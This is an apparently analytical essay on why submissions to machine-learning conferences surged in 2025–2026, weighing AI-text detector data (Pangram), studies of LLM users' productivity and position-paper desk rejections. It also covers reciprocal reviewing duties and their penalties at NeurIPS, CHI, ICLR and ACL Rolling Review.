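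Weak papers have a good enough chance of acceptance to tempt people to submit them. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the ratings for ICLR 2027, 22% of accepted papers came from the bottom half of the pool by quality. With 32% of all papers accepted, a paper from the bottom half has an average acceptance chance of about one in seven. Submitting it to three equally noisy conferences would raise that chance to as much as 37%.

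## How much AI-assisted writing added to the surge

LLMs can add to a conference's submissions in three ways. Someone can have an AI system write a whole paper and submit it with little work of their own. A working researcher can use LLMs to write code and draft text faster, and so finish more papers in a year. And a researcher who writes poorly in English can get help turning existing results into a readable paper.

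A text detector can find papers written entirely by an LLM, but it can't detect AI-written code and mostly misses light language editing. Counts of papers per researcher can show that researchers are working faster, but not why. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, warns that even if papers have become easier to produce, this does not by itself establish that AI caused a rise in submissions. Establishing that for NeurIPS would require knowing how many papers people would have submitted without LLMs.

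### How Pangram scores a paper

Most of the figures for conference papers come from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. The chairs of the NeurIPS Position Paper track used it on submissions to the track and explained the method in June 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's Pangram AI score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows, so a score of 50% means Pangram flagged about ten.

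A score of 100% means that Pangram found substantial AI text in every part of the paper. An LLM may not have written every word, because a flagged window can also contain human sentences.

Pangram rarely mistakes ordinary human writing for AI text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives the company's own false-positive rate on scientific papers as 1 in 100,000. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent evaluation by two economists, Jabarian and Imas, which found a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000. In that evaluation, Pangram missed 0.45% to 3.8% of the AI-written samples, depending on the model that wrote them. It probably misses more when authors rework the text.

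### AI-written text in 2025 and 2026

The position-paper chairs compared their submissions with samples from the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which NeurIPS renamed Evaluations and Datasets in 2026. They also scored papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers in style.

| Papers | Number | Score of at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
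|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, scored 50% or higher, and about 1% of the 204 from 2025 did. In the datasets track, the share of papers scoring at least 50% rose almost eightfold in one year, and the share scoring at least 90% rose more than tenfold.

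Position papers had much higher scores in both years. They consist mostly of argument, with few or no experiments, so an LLM can probably produce a passable one from a prompt more easily than it can produce a dataset. The chairs thought that something specific to their track was involved, in addition to a general rise in AI use. The increase since 2025 may be slightly smaller than it looks. The row for that year leaves out at least 121 of the 657 position papers that Engelhardt and Gorman counted. If those were mostly desk-rejected papers, some of which the chairs had found hard to understand, they may have contained more AI text than the rest.

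ICLR 2026 took submissions in the autumn of 2025, so it provides a measurement between the two NeurIPS deadlines. Emi ran Pangram on the submissions and found that 9% had more than half AI-generated text, while 61% were mostly human-written. A Nature report on the same analysis, as summarised by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, put fully AI-generated papers at 1% of the 19,490 that Pangram scanned. TechStory gives the number as 199. Emi wrote of "several hundred" and pointed out that ICLR had removed some fully AI-generated papers before Pangram could download them. The ICLR scores came from an earlier version of the detector than the NeurIPS scores, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

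Other detection methods give quite different estimates of LLM use. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used shifts in word frequency across 1.1 million papers to estimate how much of the text LLMs had modified. By September 2024, their estimate had reached 22% for computer science and at most 9% for mathematics. Pooling thousands of papers in this way can pick up edits too light to show in any single one. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied a version of the method to individual papers and found that only 3.31% of those submitted to ICLR 2025 had more than 15% LLM text. Light use was therefore probably common in computer science by late 2024, while papers with a lot of AI text were still rare.

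Papers with more AI text also received lower review scores. At ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviewers who showed no sign of using an LLM gave LLM-assisted papers an average rating of 4.15, against 5.12 for other papers. Emi found a similar pattern at ICLR 2026. Weak papers still count as submissions, and reviewers have to read them unless the organisers desk-reject them.

### A rough bound for 2025

The chairs' table has no row for the main track. If the main track in 2025 resembled the sample from the datasets track, the number of its papers scoring at least 50% was

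$$21{,}575\times 0.056\approx 1{,}200$$

and about 170 scored at least 90%. The main track received 5,904 more papers in 2025 than in 2024. So even if none of those 1,200 papers would have existed without LLMs, they would account for only about 20% of the rise. Without them, submissions would still have grown by 30%.

That calculation overstates AI's effect. Many researchers with high-scoring papers would have written a paper anyway, and the calculation assumes that no 2024 submissions contained AI text, though some must have. ICLR's data give a similar result. Nine per cent of its 2026 submissions is about 1,750 papers, or 22% of that conference's rise of 7,922.

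The weakest part of the estimate is its reliance on another track. If the main track had resembled the 2025 position papers, about 6,100 of its submissions would have scored at least 50%, more than the whole rise. The datasets track is a much better match because its papers report technical work and go through nearly the same review process. ICLR papers are even more similar to those in the main track, but they date from a few months later. Applying ICLR's 9% to the main track gives about 1,900 papers, or a third of the rise.

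The estimate is also uncertain because the sample contained about 56 papers that scored at least 50%. Random variation alone would allow a main-track figure from about 900 to 1,500. The chairs did not explain how they drew the sample, so there may be other errors.

More importantly, the bound covers only papers with a lot of AI-generated text. Pangram does not register light editing, and Gartenberg and colleagues note that it also cannot detect AI use in coding or background research. A paper written by hand would score near zero even if an AI agent had programmed its experiments in half the usual time, so measuring the effect of faster work on submissions requires different evidence.

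### Whether LLM users write more papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Science* in December 2025, provides the best-known evidence. It analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law).

To identify LLM users, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They used the differences in word frequency between the originals and the rewrites to estimate how much of each later abstract an LLM had written. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first month in which the estimate for one of the author's abstracts exceeded a threshold. They then followed 168,553 authors month by month and compared the LLM users with similar authors who had no such abstract.

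Researchers who adopted AI writing tools increased their output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The group with the largest gain, 89.3%, was bioRxiv authors with Asian names who worked at Asian institutions.

These gains don't carry over directly to NeurIPS. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields, including machine learning, to keep the boom in AI research from distorting their results. They also counted preprints per author, so a researcher who joins more teams looks more productive even if the teams together write no more papers. That matters in machine learning, where teams have grown. On the other hand, their data ended almost a year before the NeurIPS 2025 deadline, by which time models were better at writing and coding.

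Kusumegi and colleagues did not claim to show cause and effect. Researchers choose when to start using an LLM, and someone who has just won a grant or hired two students may take up new tools and write more papers at the same time. The detector also cannot identify which of several co-authors used the LLM.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, identified a more specific problem with the way the study dates adoption. Suppose that the detector flags each paper with probability $p$, whether or not the author uses LLMs. An author who posts $n$ papers in a month then gets at least one flag with probability

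$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.15$, the chance of at least one flag is 15% for one paper and 48% for four. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. The month before it has no flagged papers, so it tends to be quiet. Kusumegi and colleagues measured later output against that quiet month, so a return to normal output would look like a gain.

If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the spurious gain on a log scale is $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of papers the detector flags. A detector that flags 14.7% of papers would therefore produce an apparent gain of about 17% even if the real effect were zero.

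Renault and colleagues then tested the method on real data. They replaced the LLM detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract, and obtained an average gain of 0.37 on the log scale, compared with 0.36 in their replication with an LLM detector. In simulations with no real effect, the method still produced a statistically significant gain 99.8% of the time.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the problem is real but too small to explain their result. The size of the spurious gain depends on the rate at which papers are flagged, and the word search flags them at a different rate from the LLM detector. When they flagged papers at random at the detector's rate of 14.7%, the gain measured with the real detector exceeded the gain from random flagging by 0.119 on the log scale,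 or about 13%.

They also tried methods that avoid the quiet month. One identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% with a stricter threshold for detecting LLM text. This comparison has no control group, so the increase includes any general growth in output over those two years. Another method compared new adopters with a group that included people who would adopt later, which biases the estimate downwards. The estimated gain was about 7%, which the reply presents as a lower bound on the association. The same methods showed no gain in data from before ChatGPT.

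The reply makes a convincing case that some association exists, but the plausible range is now well below the original 36.2%. None of the new methods accounts for researchers choosing when to adopt AI writing tools.

### What faster work could add to a conference

Even a real gain for each user raises total submissions only as fast as use spreads. Suppose that a share $s$ of authors use LLMs and that each of them produces a fraction $e$ more papers as a result. Total output is then proportional to $1+se$, and growth from one year to the next is

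$$\frac{1+s_{2025}\,e}{1+s_{2024}\,e}-1$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of authors using AI to write rose from 20% to 50% between the two NeurIPS deadlines, while the number of authors stayed the same. Nobody has measured the actual shares.

| Gain per user ($e$) | Growth in submissions | Extra papers on the 2024 total | Share of the actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.2% (original estimate for arXiv) | 10.1% | about 1,590 | 27% |
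| 17.3% (before-and-after comparison) | 5.0% | about 790 | 13% |
| 7% (lower bound) | 2.1% | about 330 | 6% |

On these assumptions, faster work could have added several hundred papers or more, but well short of the increase of 5,904. Under the original estimate, AI use would have had to go from nobody to everybody within a year to add close to that many. A larger gain per user would mean more added papers. Coding agents may have produced such a gain by now, but there is no good estimate for spring 2025.

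The calculation also leaves out newcomers. Submissions grew up to 2025 almost entirely because there were more authors, and LLMs may have helped some new authors write a first paper they would not otherwise have finished. The Science study does not show whether this happened, because its main comparison follows researchers who were already publishing before ChatGPT. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Kwon and Yang that does cover computer science. They found that publication output rose after ChatGPT's release in a set of more than 218,000 papers, but the timing alone is weak evidence about the cause.

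### Help with English

Researchers who struggle with English have the most to gain from an LLM's writing ability, and the results of the Science study fit this idea. On arXiv, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 37.7%, compared with 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. On bioRxiv, the increases were 89.3% and 40.0%.

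Names and employers are only rough indicators of how well a person writes English, though. If language were the main reason for the gap, researchers with Asian names who worked in Asia should have gained clearly more than those who worked in English-speaking countries, but that difference was statistically significant only on bioRxiv. The dating problem could also produce a gap by itself, because if one group's abstracts trigger the detector more often, both $p$ and the spurious gain are higher for that group.

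The evidence about who uses LLMs for writing is better. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compares papers by the same authors before and after ChatGPT's release. The estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points for first authors in non-English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points for those in English-speaking countries.

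Greater use of LLMs doesn't necessarily mean more submissions. If a researcher would have submitted a paper anyway, having an LLM polish the English doesn't raise the total. Language help adds a paper only when the researcher would not have managed to write it otherwise, or uses the time saved to write another. None of these sources distinguishes added papers from merely polished ones at NeurIPS, and Pangram can't help much because it is supposed to ignore copy-editing.

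### A comparison with Organization Science

Submissions to the management journal Organization Science allow a comparison with a field outside the AI boom. Gartenberg and colleagues, the journal's task force on AI, had access to all 6,957 initial submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, including rejected ones. They scored the abstracts with Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. They also checked a sample of 230 full manuscripts and found that when the abstract scored high, the rest usually did too.

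There were 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The editors describe the earlier period as before ChatGPT, although it includes ChatGPT's first year. The number of abstracts with little or no AI text fell over time, while the number with more AI text grew enough to offset that decline and account for the whole rise.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
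|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues concluded that the rise was due mainly to AI rather than growth in the field, but the trends in the abstracts don't quite prove it. Human-written submissions fell, so some authors must have started using LLMs for papers they would have submitted anyway. If submissions had risen for some other reason while authors were switching to LLMs, the trends would look much the same.

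Their comparison of business schools is more informative. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by publications in a list of leading journals, and some schools responded by publishing more in those journals. The task force matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar publication records before 2005. After ChatGPT's release, submissions increased more at the schools that had responded to the ranking than at the others, including in every band with an AI score above 15%. Excluding mainland China and Hong Kong did not change the direction of the results. The editors acknowledge that this is a rough measure of incentives, but the result suggests that LLMs add the most papers where people already have strong reasons to publish.

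Authors do not seem to have gained much from AI text. Among teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries, papers with higher AI scores were no less likely to be rejected without review. When the editors compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted decisions, so the high rejection rates may have more to do with which authors rely heavily on LLMs than with how LLMs affect a given paper.

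Organization Science is not a good guide to the size of the effect at NeurIPS in 2025. The number of submissions with little AI text fell at the journal, while the number of NeurIPS papers scoring below 50% still grew by about 30%, on the rough bound above.

### The human-writing rule for position papers

By May 2026, AI text had become common enough at NeurIPS for one track to reject papers over it. The Position Paper track required authors to write the paper substantially themselves, use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text", and declare how they had used it. The main track had a different policy, so a high score for AI text there would not in itself have broken this rule.

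Pangram's default settings gave 273 position papers a score of 100%. The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences could cause a whole 300-word window to be flagged, so they tested smaller windows on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written. With windows of about 50 words, the average score fell to 61.8%, which meant the detector was missing much of the AI-written text. With windows of about 100 words, the average was 91%, and the chairs chose that size. The change reduced the share of submissions scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

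They then tested what kinds of AI use Pangram would flag. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 work on the passages in different ways, from proofreading to rewriting the argument. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses but did flag the clearly forbidden ones. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage, Pangram never flagged it if the AI-written share was 20% or less.

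The chairs rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and asked the authors of another 123 for evidence.

| Pangram AI score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Desk rejection |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above the threshold, or another desk rejection | 79 | Desk rejection |
| At least 50% | Authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 | Desk rejection |
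| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Evidence required |

Authors in the last group had until 15 June to supply a version history of the paper. They had to identify a version from before the AI edits and show that the edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs argued that authors should provide this evidence because reviewers would otherwise have to work out which ideas in a paper came from a person.

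Critics objected that the chairs had not calibrated the detector for such decisions. One ran Pangram on papers by the track chairs and got scores between 24% and 69%, but acknowledged that such scores do not necessarily mean that AI wrote the text. None of those papers reached the 80% threshold, but a score of 69% would have led to rejection if the authors had declared no AI use.

The chairs' tests leave some room for this objection. A false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 would mean about one wrongly flagged paper among 971, but that rate applies to text that people wrote without help. The rule allowed copy-editing, so the relevant rate is for human text that an LLM has edited. The evidence for that rate comes from ten passages, and zero errors in ten trials is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26% for a given kind of editing. The high thresholds protect against scattered errors,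 since Pangram has to flag at least 80% of a paper's windows in most cases. They offer less protection if an author ran the entire paper through the same editing tool, because the errors would then occur together.

ICLR was more cautious with its 2026 submissions. It ran automated detection on all papers and sent area chairs the results for those with a high proportion of AI text. Its organisers called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect".

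### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Applying the scores from the datasets track to the main track in both years gives a rough picture of the change.

| Main-track papers | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 50% | about 1,200 | about 13,400 | +12,200 |
| Score below 50% | about 20,400 | about 17,300 | −3,100 |
| All papers | 21,575 | 30,709 | +9,134 |

On these figures, the number of papers with a high score rose by more than the total did, while the number with a lower score fell, as human-written submissions had at Organization Science. Thousands of machine-learning researchers are very unlikely to have stopped writing papers in 2026, so many who wrote most of their own text in 2025 must have let an LLM write much of it a year later. Their papers are not additional submissions, so the 12,200 is not an estimate of how many papers AI added. It is not a useful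 upper limit either, because it exceeds the whole rise.

Papers scoring at least 90% went from about 170 to about 2,900. If none of the extra 2,700 would have existed without AI, they would explain about 30% of the 2026 rise. Some of their authors would surely have submitted something anyway, but AI may also have added papers with lower scores, and coding agents may have added others that contain no AI text.

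AI probably added a substantial number of papers in 2026, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. The evidence supports a smaller role in 2025. Papers with mostly AI-generated text probably account for no more than a fifth to a third of that year's rise, and AI may have added some more by helping researchers work faster. The claim that AI-written papers overwhelmed NeurIPS fits 2026 much better than 2025, the year whose 21,575 submissions journalists cited as evidence for it.

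## Drafting reviewers from among the authors

NeurIPS reported that its main track had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs in 2025. The organisers invited experienced people, as conferences usually do. For the first time, they also took applications from volunteers, and every team of authors had to nominate one of its members to review when it submitted a paper.

### Volunteers and nominees

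*Self-nomination for reviewing at NeurIPS 2025* (Pascanu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for volunteers. Ideally, applicants would meet several of them, but they did not need to meet all.

| To review | To serve as an area chair |
|---|---|
| A PhD in a relevant field | At least 5 papers as last author at listed conferences in the past five years |
| At least 2 papers as first author at listed venues in the past five years | At least 10 papers at listed conferences in the area of expertise |
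| At least 10 citations to papers as first author | Area chair at a listed conference at least twice in a row |
| Reviewer at a listed venue at least twice in a row | Reviewer at listed conferences at least five times in a row |
| At least 4 peer-reviewed papers, which may include workshop papers | – |

The last author of a machine-learning paper is usually the head of the research group, so the criteria for area chairs describe an established researcher. A good doctoral student could meet most of the criteria for reviewers. Applicants who met few of them could make their case in a text box, since the organisers wanted strong reviewers from unusual backgrounds. The organisers also warned that they might invite only a random subset of eligible applicants. The main track and the Datasets and Benchmarks track recruited together, then divided the recruits between them.

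Self-nomination changed who served as area chairs as well as who reviewed. The program chairs had to take more area chairs from the application forms in 2025, so more area chairs were new to the role at NeurIPS.

Koniusz and colleagues wrote that "every submission needs to nominate a reciprocal reviewer from the authors". In the call for papers, NeurIPS requested that all authors help with reviewing "if asked to do so". Any co-author might therefore have to review, and a nominee might never receive a paper.

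Neither text sets a minimum qualification for the nominee or lists any exemptions, and the NeurIPS FAQ for authors doesn't mention the rule. The NeurIPS reviewer guidelines required reviewers who had an emergency to contact their area chair and either propose a new date or say that they could not finish.

If each of the 21,575 submissions had a different nominee, the nominees would have outnumbered the 20,518 reviewers. Many papers must therefore have shared nominees, or NeurIPS left many nominees without papers to review. The program chairs did not say how many reviewers were nominees.

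### Two penalties for neglectful reviewers

In early May 2025, less than two weeks before the paper deadline, Koniusz and colleagues announced two penalties for reviewers who were also authors. They took the first from KDD, a data-mining conference. Reviews were due on 2 July, after several reminders, and authors who missed the deadline would get a specific warning. An author who still owed a review when the rebuttal week began on 24 July could not see the reviews of their own papers, and neither could their co-authors, until the missing reviews were in or five days had passed. In the worst case, a team had two days to write its rebuttal instead of seven.

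Under that schedule, a reviewer could be three weeks late without penalty. Area chairs had to start looking for emergency reviewers on 3 July, so the penalty came too late to spare them that work, although the warning may have helped. The penalty was better suited to reviewers who would otherwise never have finished.

The second penalty was desk rejection of a reviewer's own papers. An area chair or senior area chair flagged a poor review, such as a placeholder, even if it had arrived on time, and the organisers told the reviewer to fix it. If the program chairs confirmed that serious problems remained, they could reject the reviewer's papers at the meta-review stage. By then other people had already reviewed those papers, so rejecting them did not reduce the reviewing work.

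The model for this was the computer-vision conference CVPR, which in 2025 required all qualified authors to review. It rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because a co-author's reviewing had been "highly irresponsible". That figure comes from *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), an announcement by ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for the main computational linguistics conferences.

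NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because the program chairs had confirmed that a co-author was grossly negligent as a reviewer. The chairs mentioned these cases among decisions they had to reverse for reasons they could not disclose to the area chair, which suggests that the papers would otherwise have been accepted. If so, NeurIPS rejected about one paper for this reason for every 480 it accepted.

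A rarely used penalty can still deter late or poor reviews, so the low number does not mean that the policy failed. But the program chairs did not report how many reviews were late or poor before and after the change, or how many authors temporarily lost access to their reviews. In 2026, NeurIPS called the pilot successful without adding any figures.

Both penalties also fail to deter reviewers who haven't submitted a paper, and they do little to deter those whose own papers already have hopeless scores. ICML has nevertheless used the same threat to enforce its rules on AI use, rejecting the papers of reviewers who broke them. One such paper was assigned to the area chair who wrote *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (Mao, 2026).

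### The extension to area chairs

In 2026 NeurIPS applied both penalties to area chairs who submit papers. Area chairs had to write a first meta-review before the authors responded. Those who were late could not see the reviews or meta-reviews of their own submissions until they finished or, again, until two days before the rebuttal period ended. An area chair who wrote very poor meta-reviews, or who failed to engage with the reviewers despite help from a senior area chair, risked desk rejection of their own papers or a ban from future conferences. A scientific integrity chair and an ethics board would examine such cases.

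NeurIPS (2026) also changed its policy for reviewers slightly, requiring them in its main-track handbook to engage with the authors' response as well as write a decent review. It promised to tell all of a paper's co-authors, soon after submission, which of them were reviewers. The May 2025 announcement had included no such promise, so a junior author might not have known that a paper's fate depended on a colleague's reviewing.

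### The case for a duty

The simplest argument for drafting authors as reviewers is that people who create reviewing work should do some of it. CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, gives some idea of what happens without a draft. Its committee members recruit outside reviewers for each paper. In *Insights Into the Paper Track Reviewing*, Mayer and Freeman (2026) calculated how much reviewing each author should do. Every CHI paper needs four reviews, so they counted each of a paper's $n$ authors as responsible for $4/n$ of a review.

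Of the 20,972 people who submitted papers to CHI 2026, 16,465 wrote no reviews. These non-reviewers owed an average of 1.05 reviews each, or about 17,000 in total, compared with the 24,099 reviews CHI received. Thirty-three of the non-reviewers had more than ten papers each. A quarter of the reviews came from 2,748 people who had submitted nothing.

The data do not show why people did not review. Most of the non-reviewers (13,719) had only one paper, and many were probably students whom nobody would have asked to review, but the 33 prolific authors are harder to excuse.

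A duty also has an advantage of scale. As in the matching formula, let $k$ be the number of reviews each paper needs and $m$ the most papers one reviewer may take. If a conference receives $N$ submissions and each brings an average of $c$ reviewers into the pool, it has enough reviews when

$$c\,m\,N\ge k\,N\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\ge\frac{k}{m}$$

With four reviews per paper and at most five papers per reviewer, a conference needs 0.8 reviewers per submission, whether it receives 2,000 papers or 20,000. NeurIPS had 0.95 in 2025, counting reviewers who had no paper there. A conference that relies on volunteers has to find thousands more of them each time submissions jump, whereas requiring authors to review adds reviewers as submissions grow, as long as $c$ does not fall.

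Whether authors would ease the load without compulsion is a question for game theory. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, studied it with a thought experiment in which authors volunteer their papers instead of their time. An author can enter a paper in a lottery that rejects it before review with probability $L$. This hurts the author's own chances but leaves the reviewers with fewer papers, which makes their scores more accurate. If a share $\bar{w}$ of papers reaches the reviewers, the random error in their scores is

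$$\sigma_{\text{eff}}=\sigma\,\bar{w}^{\,\beta}$$

where $\sigma$ is the error when they review everything and $\beta$ measures how strongly it depends on the load. Authors value their own publications by an amount $b$ and the quality of the published literature by an amount $s$, and they also dislike rejection. Their behaviour then depends largely on the ratio $r=b/(b+s)$, which is close to 1 for people who care almost only about their own papers.

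In this model, science would benefit most if every paper below a certain quality entered the lottery, since weak papers take up reviewers' time and have little chance of acceptance. Authors deciding for themselves use a lower cutoff, so too few papers enter. Volunteering achieves most of the possible improvement only when authors care far more about the literature than about their own publications. It achieves more than 80% of the improvement when $r=0.1$, but almost none when $r=0.9$.

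The size of the improvement is less believable. Tang and colleagues mostly set $\beta=8$ and $L=0.1$. With these values, if every paper entered, the load would fall by 10% and the error by 57%, because $0.9^8\approx0.43$. A load only 9% higher would double the error. They estimated from ICLR data that errors grow with submissions, but acknowledged that precise calibration is difficult. They also assumed an acceptance rate of 10%, far below that of NeurIPS.

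The shortfall in volunteering does not depend on those particular numbers. The tragedy of the commons applies to writing reviews as well as to submitting papers. If most authors put their own careers first, they will write fewer reviews than they all want the conference to have, which is a reasonable argument for requiring them to review.

### Objections

Authors required to review may be inexperienced or careless. The NeurIPS 2025 program chairs acknowledged that recruiting at a larger scale made it more likely that less experienced people would handle a paper. One user of CSPaper, a peer-review forum, complained that some area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, were still PhD students.

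The penalties address carelessness but not inexperience. They can make someone replace a two-line placeholder with a full page, but a beginner who works hard and still misses the flaw in a proof is not negligent. Minimum qualifications address inexperience directly. ACL Rolling Review required reviewers to have two papers at the main conferences in its field and a third there or at a major AI venue. Such requirements reduce the number of authors who can review, which lowers $c$. A conference short of reviewers has to choose between strict qualifications and a large pool, as ACL Rolling Review soon had to.

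The objection that the penalties are unfair to co-authors is harder to answer. A post on CSPaper warned authors to choose their nominee carefully, because "if they slack, you're collateral damage". Even a careful choice may not protect them, since the penalties cover all of a negligent reviewer's submissions. A student can nominate a diligent colleague and still lose the paper because a senior co-author, whom NeurIPS invited separately, neglected assigned reviews.

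ACL Rolling Review hoped that shared penalties would lead teams to check that all their members did their reviews, so that area chairs would have to chase fewer reviewers. Telling co-authors who is reviewing, as NeurIPS began to do in 2026, makes this more realistic. Co-authors can then ask a colleague whether the reviews are in, but they can't check whether the reviews are any good, because reviewers have to keep them confidential. A doctoral student is also in a weak position to nag a supervisor. Withholding reviews from co-authors for up to five days seems tolerable. Rejecting a paper they may have spent a year on is much harder to justify, and the main point in its favour is that NeurIPS did it only 11 times.

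Authors who review are judging their competitors. In a conference this large, the general incentive to give other papers low scores is tiny. Even if rejecting one paper freed a place, more than 16,000 others would be competing for it. The program chairs also said they had accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold, and NeurIPS told reviewers they did not have to match the acceptance rate.

A direct rival working on the same idea is a bigger worry. The conflict rules bar people from reviewing a paper if they have shared an employer with one of its authors in the past three years, and authors must declare recent co-authors, close relatives, and doctoral supervisors and students. A rival at another university passes all those checks. The matching software may even be more likely to assign the paper to the rival, whose publications resemble it. Authors who fear a particular person can declare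 a conflict that only the program chairs can see, though the chairs may have the reason investigated. But rivals reviewed each other's work long before authors were required to review, since many invited reviewers submit papers too. Reviewers with no stake in the subject would also know less about it.

### Papers that bring no reviewer

The duty works only if the authors include someone who can review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the final reviewing committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers. In a post about its policies for 2027, ICLR reported that it accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among their authors. It noted that most conferences had published no data on this.

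Those shares of the 19,525 valid submissions come to about 3,900 papers that supplied no reviewer, including about 980 that were desk rejected. ICLR reported only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference, so the shares must be loosely rounded or refer to a larger total. Taken at face value, they also imply that about 2,900 papers went through full review without supplying a reviewer. At four reviews each, other people would have written nearly 12,000 reviews for them.

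The lower acceptance rate probably reflects the papers more than prejudice against newcomers, because ICLR reviewers do not see the authors' names. ICLR wrote that many papers in the group clearly involved poor or AI-generated content, but that many were excellent. Its overall acceptance rate of 27.4% implies a rate of about 16% for these papers once they reached full review, or roughly 460 accepted papers. Refusing to review any of the group would have saved a lot of work, but the conference would have lost those accepted papers.

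Not everyone in the group was a newcomer with a first paper. About 15% of the papers had a single author, and about 40% had authors who had submitted more than one paper without a reviewer. ICLR identified these papers by comparing author lists with the committee list, so some may have had an author who was qualified to review but did not.

For 2027, ICLR limited such authors to one paper, which may tempt them to escape the limit by giving authorship to a qualified reviewer who did not work on the paper. ICLR said it was watching for these "gift authorships" and asked people to report them. The same temptation exists wherever a paper needs a qualified author.

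### ACL Rolling Review

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has tried more versions of the duty to review than any of the conferences above. It collects papers several times a year and has them reviewed for all the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In April 2024 it began requiring at least one author per submission to volunteer as a reviewer. Some large laboratories responded by nominating the same senior author for all their papers, so these laboratories received far more reviews than they wrote.

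ARR then tried to make the work proportional to the number of papers. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle*, teams without a qualified author could nominate an experienced colleague from outside the team, who had to write four reviews for each paper. The rules became so complicated that authors worried about being desk rejected for mistakes, and the large laboratories still did too little reviewing. In May 2025 ARR adopted CVPR's approach, which allowed it to assign reviews to any qualified author. In a simulation on an earlier round of submissions, the average had been about four reviews per person.

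Unlike NeurIPS, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) published a list of acceptable reasons for not reviewing. Its *Author reviewing exemptions from July 2025 cycle* (2025) accepted parental leave, medical emergencies, natural disasters and certain senior reviewing roles. It refused exemptions for deans and for people who were on sabbatical, changing jobs or studying for an exam. ARR reasoned that anyone who agrees to be a co-author also agrees to find time for reviewing. That December, ARR's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) threatened automatic desk rejection for papers whose authors failed to register as reviewers or area chairs.

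The computational linguist Ehud Reiter noted that ACL Rolling Review (ARR) then received about 17,000 papers, up from 8,000 in the same round a year earlier (Reiter, 2026, *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*). ARR's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives exact numbers for the January and May rounds.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
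| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Qualified area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Reviewers per submission ($c$) | 0.82 | 0.62 | −24% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

The reviewer pool grew, but much too slowly to keep up with submissions. ARR papers get three reviews each, so the average reviewer's share rose from 3.7 papers to 4.8. The shortage of area chairs was worse, because their numbers hardly changed.

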